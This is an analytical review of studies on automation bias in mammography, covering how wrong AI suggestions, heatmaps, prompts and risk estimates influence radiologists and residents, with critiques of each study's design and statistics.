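Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues ran their experiment online. Two-thirds of the radiologists were from Iran and the rest from Europe. More than half usually read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI. Each rated both breasts in the same 15 mammograms, which gave 2,760 ratings. For each breast, they could click a button to see a suggested BI-RADS category. The suggestions supposedly came from a real AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made eight of the 30 wrong. Four of the wrong suggestions were too high and four were too low. Six were off by one category and the other two by two categories.

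The researchers randomly divided the participants into seven groups and used three of them to test explanations. One of the three saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and the third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart. The chart showed how far features such as the shape and margin of a mass, or the woman's age, had supposedly pushed the suggestion towards benign or malignant. A senior radiologist, not an AI system, had produced these explanations, drawing the heatmaps by hand, with red for a high probability of cancer, and scoring the features for the charts.

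The other four groups had all the explanations but differed in priming, an attempt to influence participants' attitude to AI before they started. One group watched a video about the strengths of AI in medical diagnosis, one watched a video about its pitfalls, one saw both sides, and one saw no video.

Participants chose the correct category for 78% of the breasts with a correct suggestion and 28% of those with an incorrect one. When the suggestion was too low, 73% of their ratings were also too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. Overall, 64% of their ratings were correct, compared with 73% of the suggestions.

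As in the Cologne study, harder images may account for part of the gap between participants' results with right and wrong suggestions. This matters less when comparing groups, because every group had the same images and suggestions. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to participants' errors.

The participants opened the heatmaps for 83% of the mammograms where they could, usually before looking at the suggestion, and kept them open for about 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds per mammogram. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment shows little about whether numerical explanations would help someone who studied them.

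Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues think the videos may have failed because a general message about AI mattered less to readers than the images and suggestions in front of them. The Warwick warnings that had some effect were much blunter, since they told people to ignore the prompts.

Reading time may have mattered more. Participants who saw a wrong suggestion and still chose the correct category spent an average of 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds overall. Slowing down may have helped them, or the more careful readers may have been slower anyway.

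### How much the null result rules out

The paper reports only that the explanation groups did not differ significantly in "diagnosis errors", and it matters how those errors were measured. Elsewhere, it gives average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 of a category for participants with more and less experience of AI, respectively. But 36% of all ratings were wrong by at least one category, so the averages can be this small only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low.

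If the researchers compared the explanation groups in the same way, they could have missed a large benefit. For example, if heatmaps halved the influence of every wrong suggestion, readers would give fewer ratings that were too high and fewer that were too low. The two reductions would be similar, so the average error would hardly change.

A more informative result is that about 54% of the ratings that were too low came after a participant had looked at a suggestion that was too low, and that these cases were spread fairly evenly across the seven groups. Only one group had no heatmap. If heatmaps had halved this kind of error, that group should have made about twice as many such errors as each of the others, and the spread would have been clearly uneven.

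The experiment could have missed a smaller benefit. Seven equal groups would have had about 13 people each, and each person saw only eight wrong suggestions. If those decisions are treated as independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 13 percentage points. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that explanations do not halve errors, at least when suggestions are too low, but weak evidence that they do not reduce errors by a tenth.

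### Following advice and abandoning a correct reading

Pesapane and colleagues ran their study at one centre between March and June 2024. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with an AI system's BI-RADS-like recommendations, then with the recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

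Each reader had 60 altered cases. In half of these, the reader saw the recommendation before making a decision, and the researchers counted how often the reader followed the wrong advice, which they called automation bias. In the other half, the reader decided first and then saw the recommendation, and the researchers counted how often the reader changed a correct decision to match the wrong advice. They called this "anchoring-related revision bias", which is confusing because anchoring usually means keeping to a first impression, not abandoning it.

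| Reader's error | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice seen first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Abandoned a correct first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Some readers who saw wrong advice before giving an answer, and followed it, would have made the same error alone. Results from the unaided session could show how many, but the published rates still include them. The influence is much clearer when a reader changes a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

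The similar percentages are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that reading first gives a little protection. The 180 seem to include cases where the first reading was already wrong, leaving no correct reading to abandon. If 80% of the first readings were correct, for example, the readers abandoned 61 of 144 correct readings, or 42%. Readers whose first category was wrong would add further errors to the final total.

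In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output, calling this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. But many readers in this experiment formed a correct opinion and then dropped it, so forming one first was evidently not enough to protect them. The advice may still be good for other reasons, such as keeping a record of when the software changed a reader's mind.

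The reduction with heatmaps may also be smaller than the table suggests. In a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following advice seen first by 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), whereas the raw counts give a ratio of 0.38. Applying an odds ratio of 0.56 to the original rate of 36.1% gives about 24%, rather than 17.8%. For abandoned readings, the adjusted ratio was 0.61, which also implies a rate of about 24%. A fall of that size would still be worthwhile if the heatmaps caused it.

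### What a Grad-CAM heatmap shows

The heatmaps in this experiment came from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method for estimating which parts of an image contributed to a particular output of a neural network.

The type of network usually used for images passes the mammogram through many layers of filters. The later layers produce coarse grids, each showing where in the image the network detected a particular learned pattern. One grid might respond to dense patches with ragged edges and another to clusters of bright specks, although the patterns often have no simple name.

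Grad-CAM starts from the output to be explained, such as the score for cancer, *y*. For each grid *A*ₖ, it calculates how much *y* would rise if the values in that grid rose slightly. The average of these slopes over the whole grid is the grid's weight, *w*ₖ. Grad-CAM then combines the grids at every position:

heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … )

An area is hot if it contains patterns that raise the score. The software sets negative values to zero, so evidence against cancer does not appear. It then enlarges the coarse result to the size of the mammogram and overlays it in colour.

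A red patch over a mass on a heat map shows that something there raised the score, but not whether the network responded to the mass's edge, its density or a blood vessel crossing it. The colour is also not a probability. Software commonly rescales each map so that its hottest area is red, so a healthy breast with a low score can have a patch as red as one on an obvious cancer.

This makes a Grad-CAM map quite different from the hand-drawn maps that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used, where red was supposed to mean a high probability of cancer. A drawn map can also neatly outline the lesion. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists initially found real heatmaps unintuitive because the heat lay mainly around a tumour's border, while they were looking at the lesion itself.

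### When the map and the category disagree

Suppose the AI system correctly puts a cancer in category 4 because it has detected a suspicious mass, and the researchers then change the displayed category to 3, which means "probably benign". The network's original score has not changed, so a Grad-CAM map calculated from that score would still highlight the mass.

The reader would then see reassuring advice beside a map pointing to the cancer. The map would be a second piece of advice, based on the system's original and probably better assessment, rather than an explanation of the first. A reader who noticed the conflict would have good reason to look again.

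A real error would usually look different. If the network misses a faint cancer and therefore suggests category 2, the map will probably be cold over the cancer, with any heat on harmless tissue. If the network mistakes overlapping tissue for a tumour, the map will be hot over that tissue. In both cases the map and the category come from the same mistake, so they support each other. Pesapane now warns that saliency maps, as such heatmaps are generally called, indicate "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

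AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers changed the recommendations, but does not mention any changes to the heatmaps. If the researchers left the heatmaps unchanged, their test was unusually favourable to heatmaps, because it gave readers a clue that most real errors would not provide. It would fairly test what happens when software displays the wrong label for a correct analysis, but that fault is rare compared with an incorrect analysis.

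The clue may have been weaker than this example suggests. Moving a cancer from category 5 to 4 still leaves a suspicious category beside a hot map, so the two don't obviously conflict. Rescaled colours would also make it harder to tell a map for category 3 from one for category 4. If the network produced a separate score for every category, the researchers could have recalculated each map for the category they displayed, which would have removed much of the mismatch.

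The 2023 experiment is also a reason to doubt that this explains the whole disagreement. Its senior radiologist drew each heatmap around the area most likely to be considered diseased. Unless the radiologist changed the colours to match the wrong suggestions, those maps also gave readers accurate information that conflicted with the advice. The readers opened most of them and still followed the wrong suggestions.

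### The order of the sessions

Every reader in the 2026 study used the heatmaps in the last of the three sessions. By then they had seen all 200 mammograms twice, once with the AI system. A month is long enough to forget most ordinary mammograms, but readers may remember a striking cancer or a case where the recommendation seemed odd.

The readers had also had a chance to learn about the system. Nobody told them that 30% of the recommendations were altered, but an experienced radiologist who disagrees with dozens of recommendations may become more sceptical. The rate of following wrong advice could then have fallen in the third session even if the heatmaps had been useless. Practice could also have contributed to the rise in accuracy on the unaltered cases, from 86.2% in the unaided session to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

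A stronger design would have given half the readers the heatmaps in the second session and removed them in the third. If the heatmaps were responsible, those readers should have become more susceptible to wrong advice in the third session. The 2023 experiment avoided the problem by giving different explanations to different people, but the groups it compared were small and their members varied in ability.

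Only six readers from one centre took part, so a change in one or two people's habits could also have had a large effect on the averages. The two least experienced readers had the largest absolute reduction, but two people are too few to predict reliably how junior radiologists elsewhere would respond. The six were specialists in breast imaging, unlike many of the radiologists in the 2023 experiment, and may have been better at noticing when a map did not fit the advice.

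### Half the cases malignant

Half the mammograms in the 2026 study showed cancers, which probably affected how readers interpreted the heatmaps. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied a Swedish set with the same proportion. Their radiologists detected 81% of the cancers without AI, whereas the original screening readers had detected 61%. This difference is consistent with the experiments on rare targets.

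When the researchers added an AI system calibrated for ordinary screening, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Readers differed in how often wrong AI information led them to change a positive assessment to a negative one. The reading with AI also came second in this study, six weeks after the reading without it, so repetition may explain some of the change.

In a test set where half the women have cancer, a reader who sees a hot area on the heat map alongside a benign category has good reason to trust the heat map. In screening, nearly all the hot areas would be on healthy tissue. Readers would have to dismiss them, as they once dismissed false CAD marks, and might stop treating a conflict between the map and the category as a warning.

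Pesapane and colleagues accept that their set had far more cancers and AI errors than a clinic would see. They present the results as showing that wrong advice influences readers and that this influence can be reduced, but do not offer the percentages as estimates for screening.

### Explanations of correct advice

Studies of other scans often report that explanations help, but mostly when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed doctors chest X-rays with correct advice. Marking the relevant area significantly improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency doctors. Radiologists' improvement was small and not significant, but they became more confident, which would be a drawback if the advice were wrong.

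*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a larger trial in which 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 brain CT scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus marked areas. The AI was wrong 20% of the time. When it was right and showed the marked areas, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. This comparison does not separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of the correct prediction.

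The researchers also found that rejecting correct advice reduced overall accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. The AI gave four times as much correct advice as wrong advice, which helps explain this result. An explanation that makes readers more sceptical of all advice could therefore reduce their errors on wrong advice and still leave them less accurate overall.

Participants in the 2023 mammography experiment were wrong 70% of the time when they went against a suggestion, so more scepticism alone would not have helped them. It would not have helped the inexperienced readers in Cologne either.

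### Showing how certain the system is

Dratsch also proposed that AI systems show how reliable each suggestion is. In the BI-RADS 4 study, a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, and they considered it the least useful form of assistance. A heatmap combined with the system's certainty improved accuracy by 2.8%. The certainty level also had the most influence on readers' willingness to change a diagnosis, but the average improvement does not show how often a wrong suggestion shown with high certainty made them abandon a correct diagnosis.

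Researchers presented a newer version of the idea at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that shows readers how reliable its interpretation of a mammogram is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of women with a negative result did not have cancer. Calling every woman healthy in English screening would give a negative predictive value of about 99.1%, so the 94.6% presumably comes from a set with a much higher proportion of cancers. Neither percentage measures how often readers accept a wrong suggestion that the system has labelled reliable.

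## The eye-tracking study of British screening readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI system, whereas the researchers in the Cologne and heatmap studies invented the wrong suggestions. Ten NHS screening readers examined 60 cases without the system and, six weeks later, with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the cancers the system had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. They also recalled fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, so part of the fall in sensitivity may reflect a general reluctance to recall in the second round.

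### Sixty cases and the system's own errors

The readers had a median of 14 years' experience and had used AI very little. News reports call them radiologists, but some may have been radiographers, who make up about half the readers in the UK programme according to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*.

The system, made by the company Lunit, scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. In this study it showed a prompt, with its score, for every region that scored 10 or more. Pathology or three years of follow-up established whether each woman had cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the system had got wrong:

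| | System correct | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 women with cancer | 26 | 14 |
| 20 healthy women | 6 | 14 |

In this set, the system's sensitivity was 65% and its specificity 30%. On the City group's measure of skill (sensitivity + specificity − 1), it would score −0.05, slightly worse than recalling women at random.

In this study, unlike the Cologne experiment, the same people also read the same images unaided. The computer's errors were also ones that readers might see at work. Unaided, the median reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the computer missed, so detection had further to fall than in the British trial, where unaided readers recalled only 43% of the cancers that CAD missed.

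### The results

The main comparisons, with p-values from the researchers' abstract and from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, were:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers the system missed | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Specificity, healthy women it marked | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |
| Fixations per second, missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
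| Length of a fixation, healthy women it marked | 0.56 s | 0.54 s | below 0.01 |

A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. The median of 39% is halfway between five and six of the 14 cancers, so the typical reader missed four or five of the ten they had found unaided.

The p-values suggest that all ten readers did worse on the missed cancers. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences and checks whether they mostly go the same way. With ten readers, the smallest p-value the exact test can give is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002, and it gives that value only if all ten changed in the same direction. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings is unlikely to lower all ten scores.

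Published accounts disagree about which cases drew shorter fixations. AuntMinnie links them to the missed cancers, whereas the researchers' abstract links them to the healthy women with false marks. The abstract is almost certainly right, because Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the interpretation given in the full paper, published in *Radiology* that July: "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false-positive] prompts". Pesapane also writes that readers looked for less time at the cases with cancer, which appears to repeat the mistake.

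### Fewer recalls of both kinds

Without AI, the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the system had marked (79%). This rate was higher than for the women with missed cancers and about 20 times the recall rate in English screening. The healthy women's mammograms must have looked suspicious, and the readers probably recalled women more readily than they would at work. The 71% sensitivity is therefore less impressive, because some of it may have come from recalling almost anyone with a doubtful feature.

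With AI, recalls fell from 79% to 61% of the healthy women and from 71% to 39% of the women with missed cancers. The bell-curve calculation applied earlier to the City group's experiment can roughly separate a general reluctance to recall from an effect specific to the missed cancers. The readers' threshold for recall seems to have risen by 0.52 standard deviations for the healthy women and 0.84 for those with missed cancers. If it had risen by 0.52 for both, sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen to about 52%. A general reluctance to recall could then explain about 20 of the 32 percentage points lost, leaving about 12 for the effect of the missing prompts.

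This estimate is crude because it relies on medians from ten people. It may also overstate general caution, since the scores beside the false marks could have reassured readers about those particular women.

Expecting help from the AI system could itself have made readers more cautious, as Alberdi and colleagues had suggested about CAD. But every reader did the unaided round first, so they could have approached the test more cautiously the second time even without AI. The same problem affects the fall in recalls that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues reported. The two explanations would have been easier to tell apart if half of Taib's readers had started with AI.

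Memory is a less likely explanation for the lost cancers, because readers who remembered a suspicious case from six weeks earlier should have found the cancer more easily.

### Why specificity rose on the wrongly marked cases

In the British trial, readers recalled slightly more of the healthy women whose mammograms had marks when they could see the marks. Unlike CAD marks, Lunit's prompts had scores, many of which may have been low.

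AuntMinnie shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did with AI. The case counts as a false positive because its scores reached the threshold of 10. But a score of 10 out of 100 may reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot.

Pesapane warns against treating such scores as probabilities. An output of 87, for example, does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Readers in this study evidently did not take low scores literally, since a 10% chance of cancer is well above the level at which BI-RADS calls for a biopsy.

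Missing prompts could have helped as well, by reassuring readers who were worried about an area that the system had left unmarked.

Hall concludes that the readers handled false prompts well and maintained good specificity. That is generous, because the median reader still recalled eight or nine of these 14 healthy women. The readers were also experienced, whereas false marks mainly influenced novices in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*.

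### Looking less or deciding differently

Hall quotes Taib and colleagues' full paper as attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Pesapane goes further, saying that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism: "The visual search itself contracted." This is the first of the two explanations the City group proposed in 2004, which were a shortened search and a changed interpretation.

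The change in gaze seems too small to support that. Fixations per second fell by 6%, or from about 14 fixations to 13 in a 30-second reading. If the chance of finding a cancer fell in proportion, sensitivity would drop from 71% to about 66%, not to 39%.

The average could hide larger changes in some readings. If the whole decline occurred in the roughly one third of readings in which the reader lost a cancer, the fixation rate in those readings would have fallen by about a fifth, which might matter for a faint lesion. The location of the fixations also matters, since a reader can make the usual number without any of them landing on the cancer.

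The measurements are also hard to interpret. People looking at a picture usually make about three fixations a second, so a rate below 0.5 suggests that the researchers counted only some of them. AuntMinnie describes the cameras as recording "maintained gaze over specific image areas". It also gives a p-value of 0.001 for fixation length, which is too low for a Wilcoxon test on ten pairs, so the researchers must have compared individual readings or something similar. Readings by one person are not independent, so differences as small as 0.02 seconds may be less certain than their p-values suggest.

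Shorter fixations need not mean careless reading either. Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, tracked 20 people reading 60 mammograms that were easy or hard for radiologists, for an AI system or for both. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both, second shortest on cases that were hard only for the AI, and longest on cases that were hard for both. Taib's readers may have made shorter fixations on healthy women's mammograms because a low score had reassured them, or because they had seen the images before. Familiarity alone should have affected every type of case, but the researchers found changes only where the system was wrong.

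Eye-tracking researchers usually classify missed cancers by whether and how long the reader looked at them. In a search error, the reader never looks at the cancer. In a recognition error, the reader looks too briefly to register it, and in a decision error, the reader looks for longer but dismisses it. Missing prompts should lead to more search errors in the AI round if they shorten the search, and more decision errors if they change the interpretation, but a count of fixations per second cannot distinguish between these effects.

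Other evidence makes dismissal plausible. *Follow My Eye* (2022), a paper on using gaze data to train diagnostic software, cites an earlier mammography study in which readers located 57% of cancers within the first second. Cancers that an AI system misses may take longer to find, but readers who look at a lesion that early would still see it even if they later cut their search short. When unaided, Taib's readers also recalled most of the healthy women whose mammograms looked suspicious, so they were noticing many doubtful features and having to decide about them. Most likely, they saw many of the lost cancers and decided against recall, and a slightly less thorough search added to the losses.

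### A Dutch-led study in which AI helped

An eye-tracking study from a year earlier had a much more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 examinations with and without a different system, Transpara. The radiologists had a median of 12 years' experience (range 4 to 32). Half the women had cancer.

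The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy woman. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
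| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast near a fixation | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

With AI, readers spent more time looking at the cancers and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. They did not find that AI led readers to look at the lesion any sooner, perhaps because the marks were not always in view from the start. A figure caption in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) compares how much of the breast readers looked at before and after the markers were switched on.

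The researchers also divided missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, according to RSNA. Readers missed cancers in 165 readings without AI and 115 with it, and most of these probably involved cancers that were hard for everyone. The division by error type would be more informative for a set like Taib's, which has many cancers that readers could find and the system could not.

The two studies, which seem to contradict each other, differ most in how often the system was wrong. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe noted in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that Transpara alone did better on the Dutch-led study's cases than the radiologists did with its help. Lunit's product did worse than chance on the cases in Taib's study because the researchers had picked so many that it got wrong.

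If a system misses one cancer in 20 and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those cancers, their overall sensitivity falls by only 1.6 points, which a small gain on the other 19 would outweigh. In Taib's set, the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the same loss lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points. Readers could therefore respond to AI in the same way in both studies and still improve in one and get worse in the other.

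The gaze results fit this too. Looking longer at the system's mark and less at everything else is a good use of 30 seconds if the mark is on the cancer, but it takes attention away from a cancer somewhere else. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. A mistakenly low score for a cancer would reassure them and speed them up in the same way.

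Wolfe thought that the readers in the Dutch-led study "could have had more faith in this AI", while Taib's readers seem to have trusted theirs too much. Both judgements can be right, because a reader looking at a single case usually cannot tell whether the AI's output is correct.

### Gain and loss in the same reader

One radiologist in a small chest X-ray study showed both effects. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes on the images to imitate an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures.

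With the boxes, one radiologist's overall sensitivity hardly changed, from 79% to 81%, and specificity rose from 63% to 82%. Despite these better totals, the same reader's correct answers fell from eight to two on the 12 X-rays that had a nodule but no box. The other two readers did slightly better on these 12 when boxes were in use.

On X-rays with a correct box, the readers found the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, read for 4.9 seconds longer and looked at more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this wider search with the narrower one in Gommers's study and suggest that the effect of prompts varies with the type of scan.

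The order of the sessions is another possible cause. Matsumoto's readers had the boxes in the first session, while Taib's had AI in the second. In both studies, readers looked less in the second session, as they might with images they had already seen. The X-ray study had only three readers, too few to rule out an effect of session order.

### Where to set the threshold

Taib and colleagues argue that manufacturers should choose algorithms and thresholds that leave as few cancers unprompted as possible, because readers can dismiss false prompts but tend to miss cancers the system doesn't prompt. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts. AuntMinnie reports that median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Cases with many prompts may also be harder to read, so the prompts may not have caused all of the difference.

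For a given algorithm, these two aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to mark more cancers also marks more of everything else. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes an American evaluation in which the AI system's sensitivity was 74.4% when only "elevated risk" results counted as positive. Counting "intermediate risk" results as well raised sensitivity to 94.0%, but also raised the share of women flagged from 14.0% to 41.8%. At the English cancer rate, that would mean flagging 278 more women in every 1,000 to mark about two more cancers.

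Some products already favor sensitivity over specificity. *Evaluation of a digital breast tomosynthesis cancer detection AI* (2026), a British study, reported a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 71.4% at the manufacturer's preset threshold.

Taib's results suggest that readers might also dismiss prompts added by lowering the threshold. The threshold was already only 10 out of 100, so the added prompts would score below 10. A cancer marked with such a low score would look to the reader much like the low-scoring false marks that readers in this study tended to dismiss. A better algorithm that gave the cancer a high score would avoid this problem.

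How much a missed prompt matters also depends on the size of the cancer and the time until the next screen. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the cancers their AI system missed were often small, and concluded that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results in annual screening. England invites women for screening every three years, which gives a small cancer more time to grow.

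Another approach leaves the threshold alone and tells readers when the system is unsure. A system presented at the 2026 RSNA meeting sorts cases into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* that sensitivity was 61.7% unaided, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the three groups (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. The system's developers want larger studies. The approach would not help with a cancer that the system places among the reliable negatives.

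### What the editorials recommend

*Radiology* published two editorials with Taib's paper. Paola Clauser, of the Medical University of Vienna, was struck that experienced readers judged false marks sensibly but were misled when marks were missing. In a passage Hall quotes, Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the system perform worse. Each institution should therefore regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

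Such tests could catch a system that has deteriorated, although a small clinic might struggle to collect enough cancer cases. They would do less about the problem in Taib's study, where the readers had little experience of AI and so had not learned to trust it over years of use. Even a system that passes every test will miss some cancers, and testing the software alone does not measure how readers respond when it does.

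Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, address that gap in the second editorial. According to AuntMinnie, they argue that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system, including the people, and follow how readers' behaviour changes as they gain experience with AI. Taib and colleagues call their own experiment a pilot study. Its 14 missed cancers came from one product, and each accounted for seven percentage points of a reader's score, so a different 14 could have given a noticeably larger or smaller loss.

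## Why inexperienced readers were misled most

The ten readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience, yet with AI they found far fewer of the cancers that the system had missed than they did without it. Experience seemed to help in the Cologne experiment, where radiologists with a few months of mammography experience did much worse with wrong suggestions than those with a decade. Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that they also influenced very experienced ones.

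Several other experiments also found novices easier to mislead, probably because they are less able to tell when a suggestion is wrong, so deferring to the software is often sensible for them. This would explain the results on wrong categories and false marks. It is less clear whether experience protects readers when a mark is missing, because the evidence on missing marks comes mainly from experienced readers.

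### Six radiologists in three pairs

Pesapane and colleagues divided the six radiologists in their heatmap study into pairs with low, medium and high experience. AuntMinnieEurope gives percentages for the least and most experienced pairs when they used AI without heatmaps. The counts and the middle column below follow from the study's totals, if each pair had 60 altered cases of each kind:

| Reader's error | Least experienced pair | Middle pair | Most experienced pair |
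|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice seen first | 25 (41.7%) | 22 (36.7%) | 18 (30.0%) |
| Abandoned a correct first reading | 23 (38.3%) | 21 (35.0%) | 17 (28.3%) |

Errors fell with experience in both rows, but the top and bottom pairs differed by only six or seven decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the 11.7-point gap in the first row would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The researchers advise caution about these subgroups.

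With heatmaps, when the least experienced pair of readers saw wrong advice first, they followed it in 20.0% of cases. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases, so the gap between the pairs nearly disappeared.

All six were breast radiologists, so even the least experienced pair probably knew more about mammography than most of the Cologne readers. That may be why experience made less difference here.

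### Residents with wrong risk estimates

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) compared larger groups in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, but didn't show them any images. They recruited 20 residents (doctors training to be radiologists). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

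ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated 15 fictional cases, each describing a patient and her scan findings, and two radiologists checked them. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

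They then randomly gave each resident one of two forms, so every case had the right estimate for some residents and the wrong one for others. Harder cases therefore cannot explain worse results with wrong estimates, although they might in the Cologne experiment.

Residents gave each case a BI-RADS category and chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. Wrong estimates reduced the accuracy of these management decisions from 84.0% to 67.3%. By group, the results were:

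| Correct answers | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Management, early-stage residents | 58 of 75 (77.3%) | 34 of 75 (45.3%) |
| Management, advanced residents | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 67 of 75 (89.3%) |
| BI-RADS group, early-stage residents | 43 of 75 (57.3%) | 29 of 75 (38.7%) |
| BI-RADS group, advanced residents | 66 of 75 (88.0%) | 64 of 75 (85.3%) |

There were 25 fewer correct management decisions with wrong estimates, and early-stage residents accounted for 24 of that difference. Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave right estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. The early-stage residents seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

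Like the Cologne experiment, this one had no unaided condition. The advanced residents had both more years of training and a breast rotation, and either could have made them less likely to be misled. The text described the abnormality, so readers did not have to find it. The results therefore apply to judging a known finding and provide little evidence about how readers search an image.

### Why residents changed their ratings

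In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked residents in Craiova, Romania, for their reasons. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience rated 223 breasts on real mammograms. At least four weeks later, they saw the same images with their own earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI system.

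The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). In 37% of these changes, they said the AI system had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in 32% they said they trusted it over their own first judgement. The rest had other or unclear reasons. In another 325 readings, they changed only their confidence, citing trust in the AI system 83% of the time.

Two experts had agreed on a category for each breast. Of the 216 changes, 131 moved the resident's category closer to the experts' and 80 moved it further away. The researchers did not deliberately insert errors into the AI's output, and no group read the images a second time without AI, so bad advice may not have caused all 80.

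The residents gave high confidence ratings (4 or 5 out of 5) in 81% of readings, up from 70%, but their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. They did recognise more of the breasts that the experts had placed in category 4 or 5 (82%, up from 72%).

Residents with similar experience also responded differently from one another. One changed 4.9% of the categories and another 13.9%. One made 14 upgrades and two downgrades, while another made seven upgrades and 23 downgrades. With only two or three readers in a group, as in the heatmap study, differences between individuals could easily be mistaken for an effect of experience.

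### When a reader should give way

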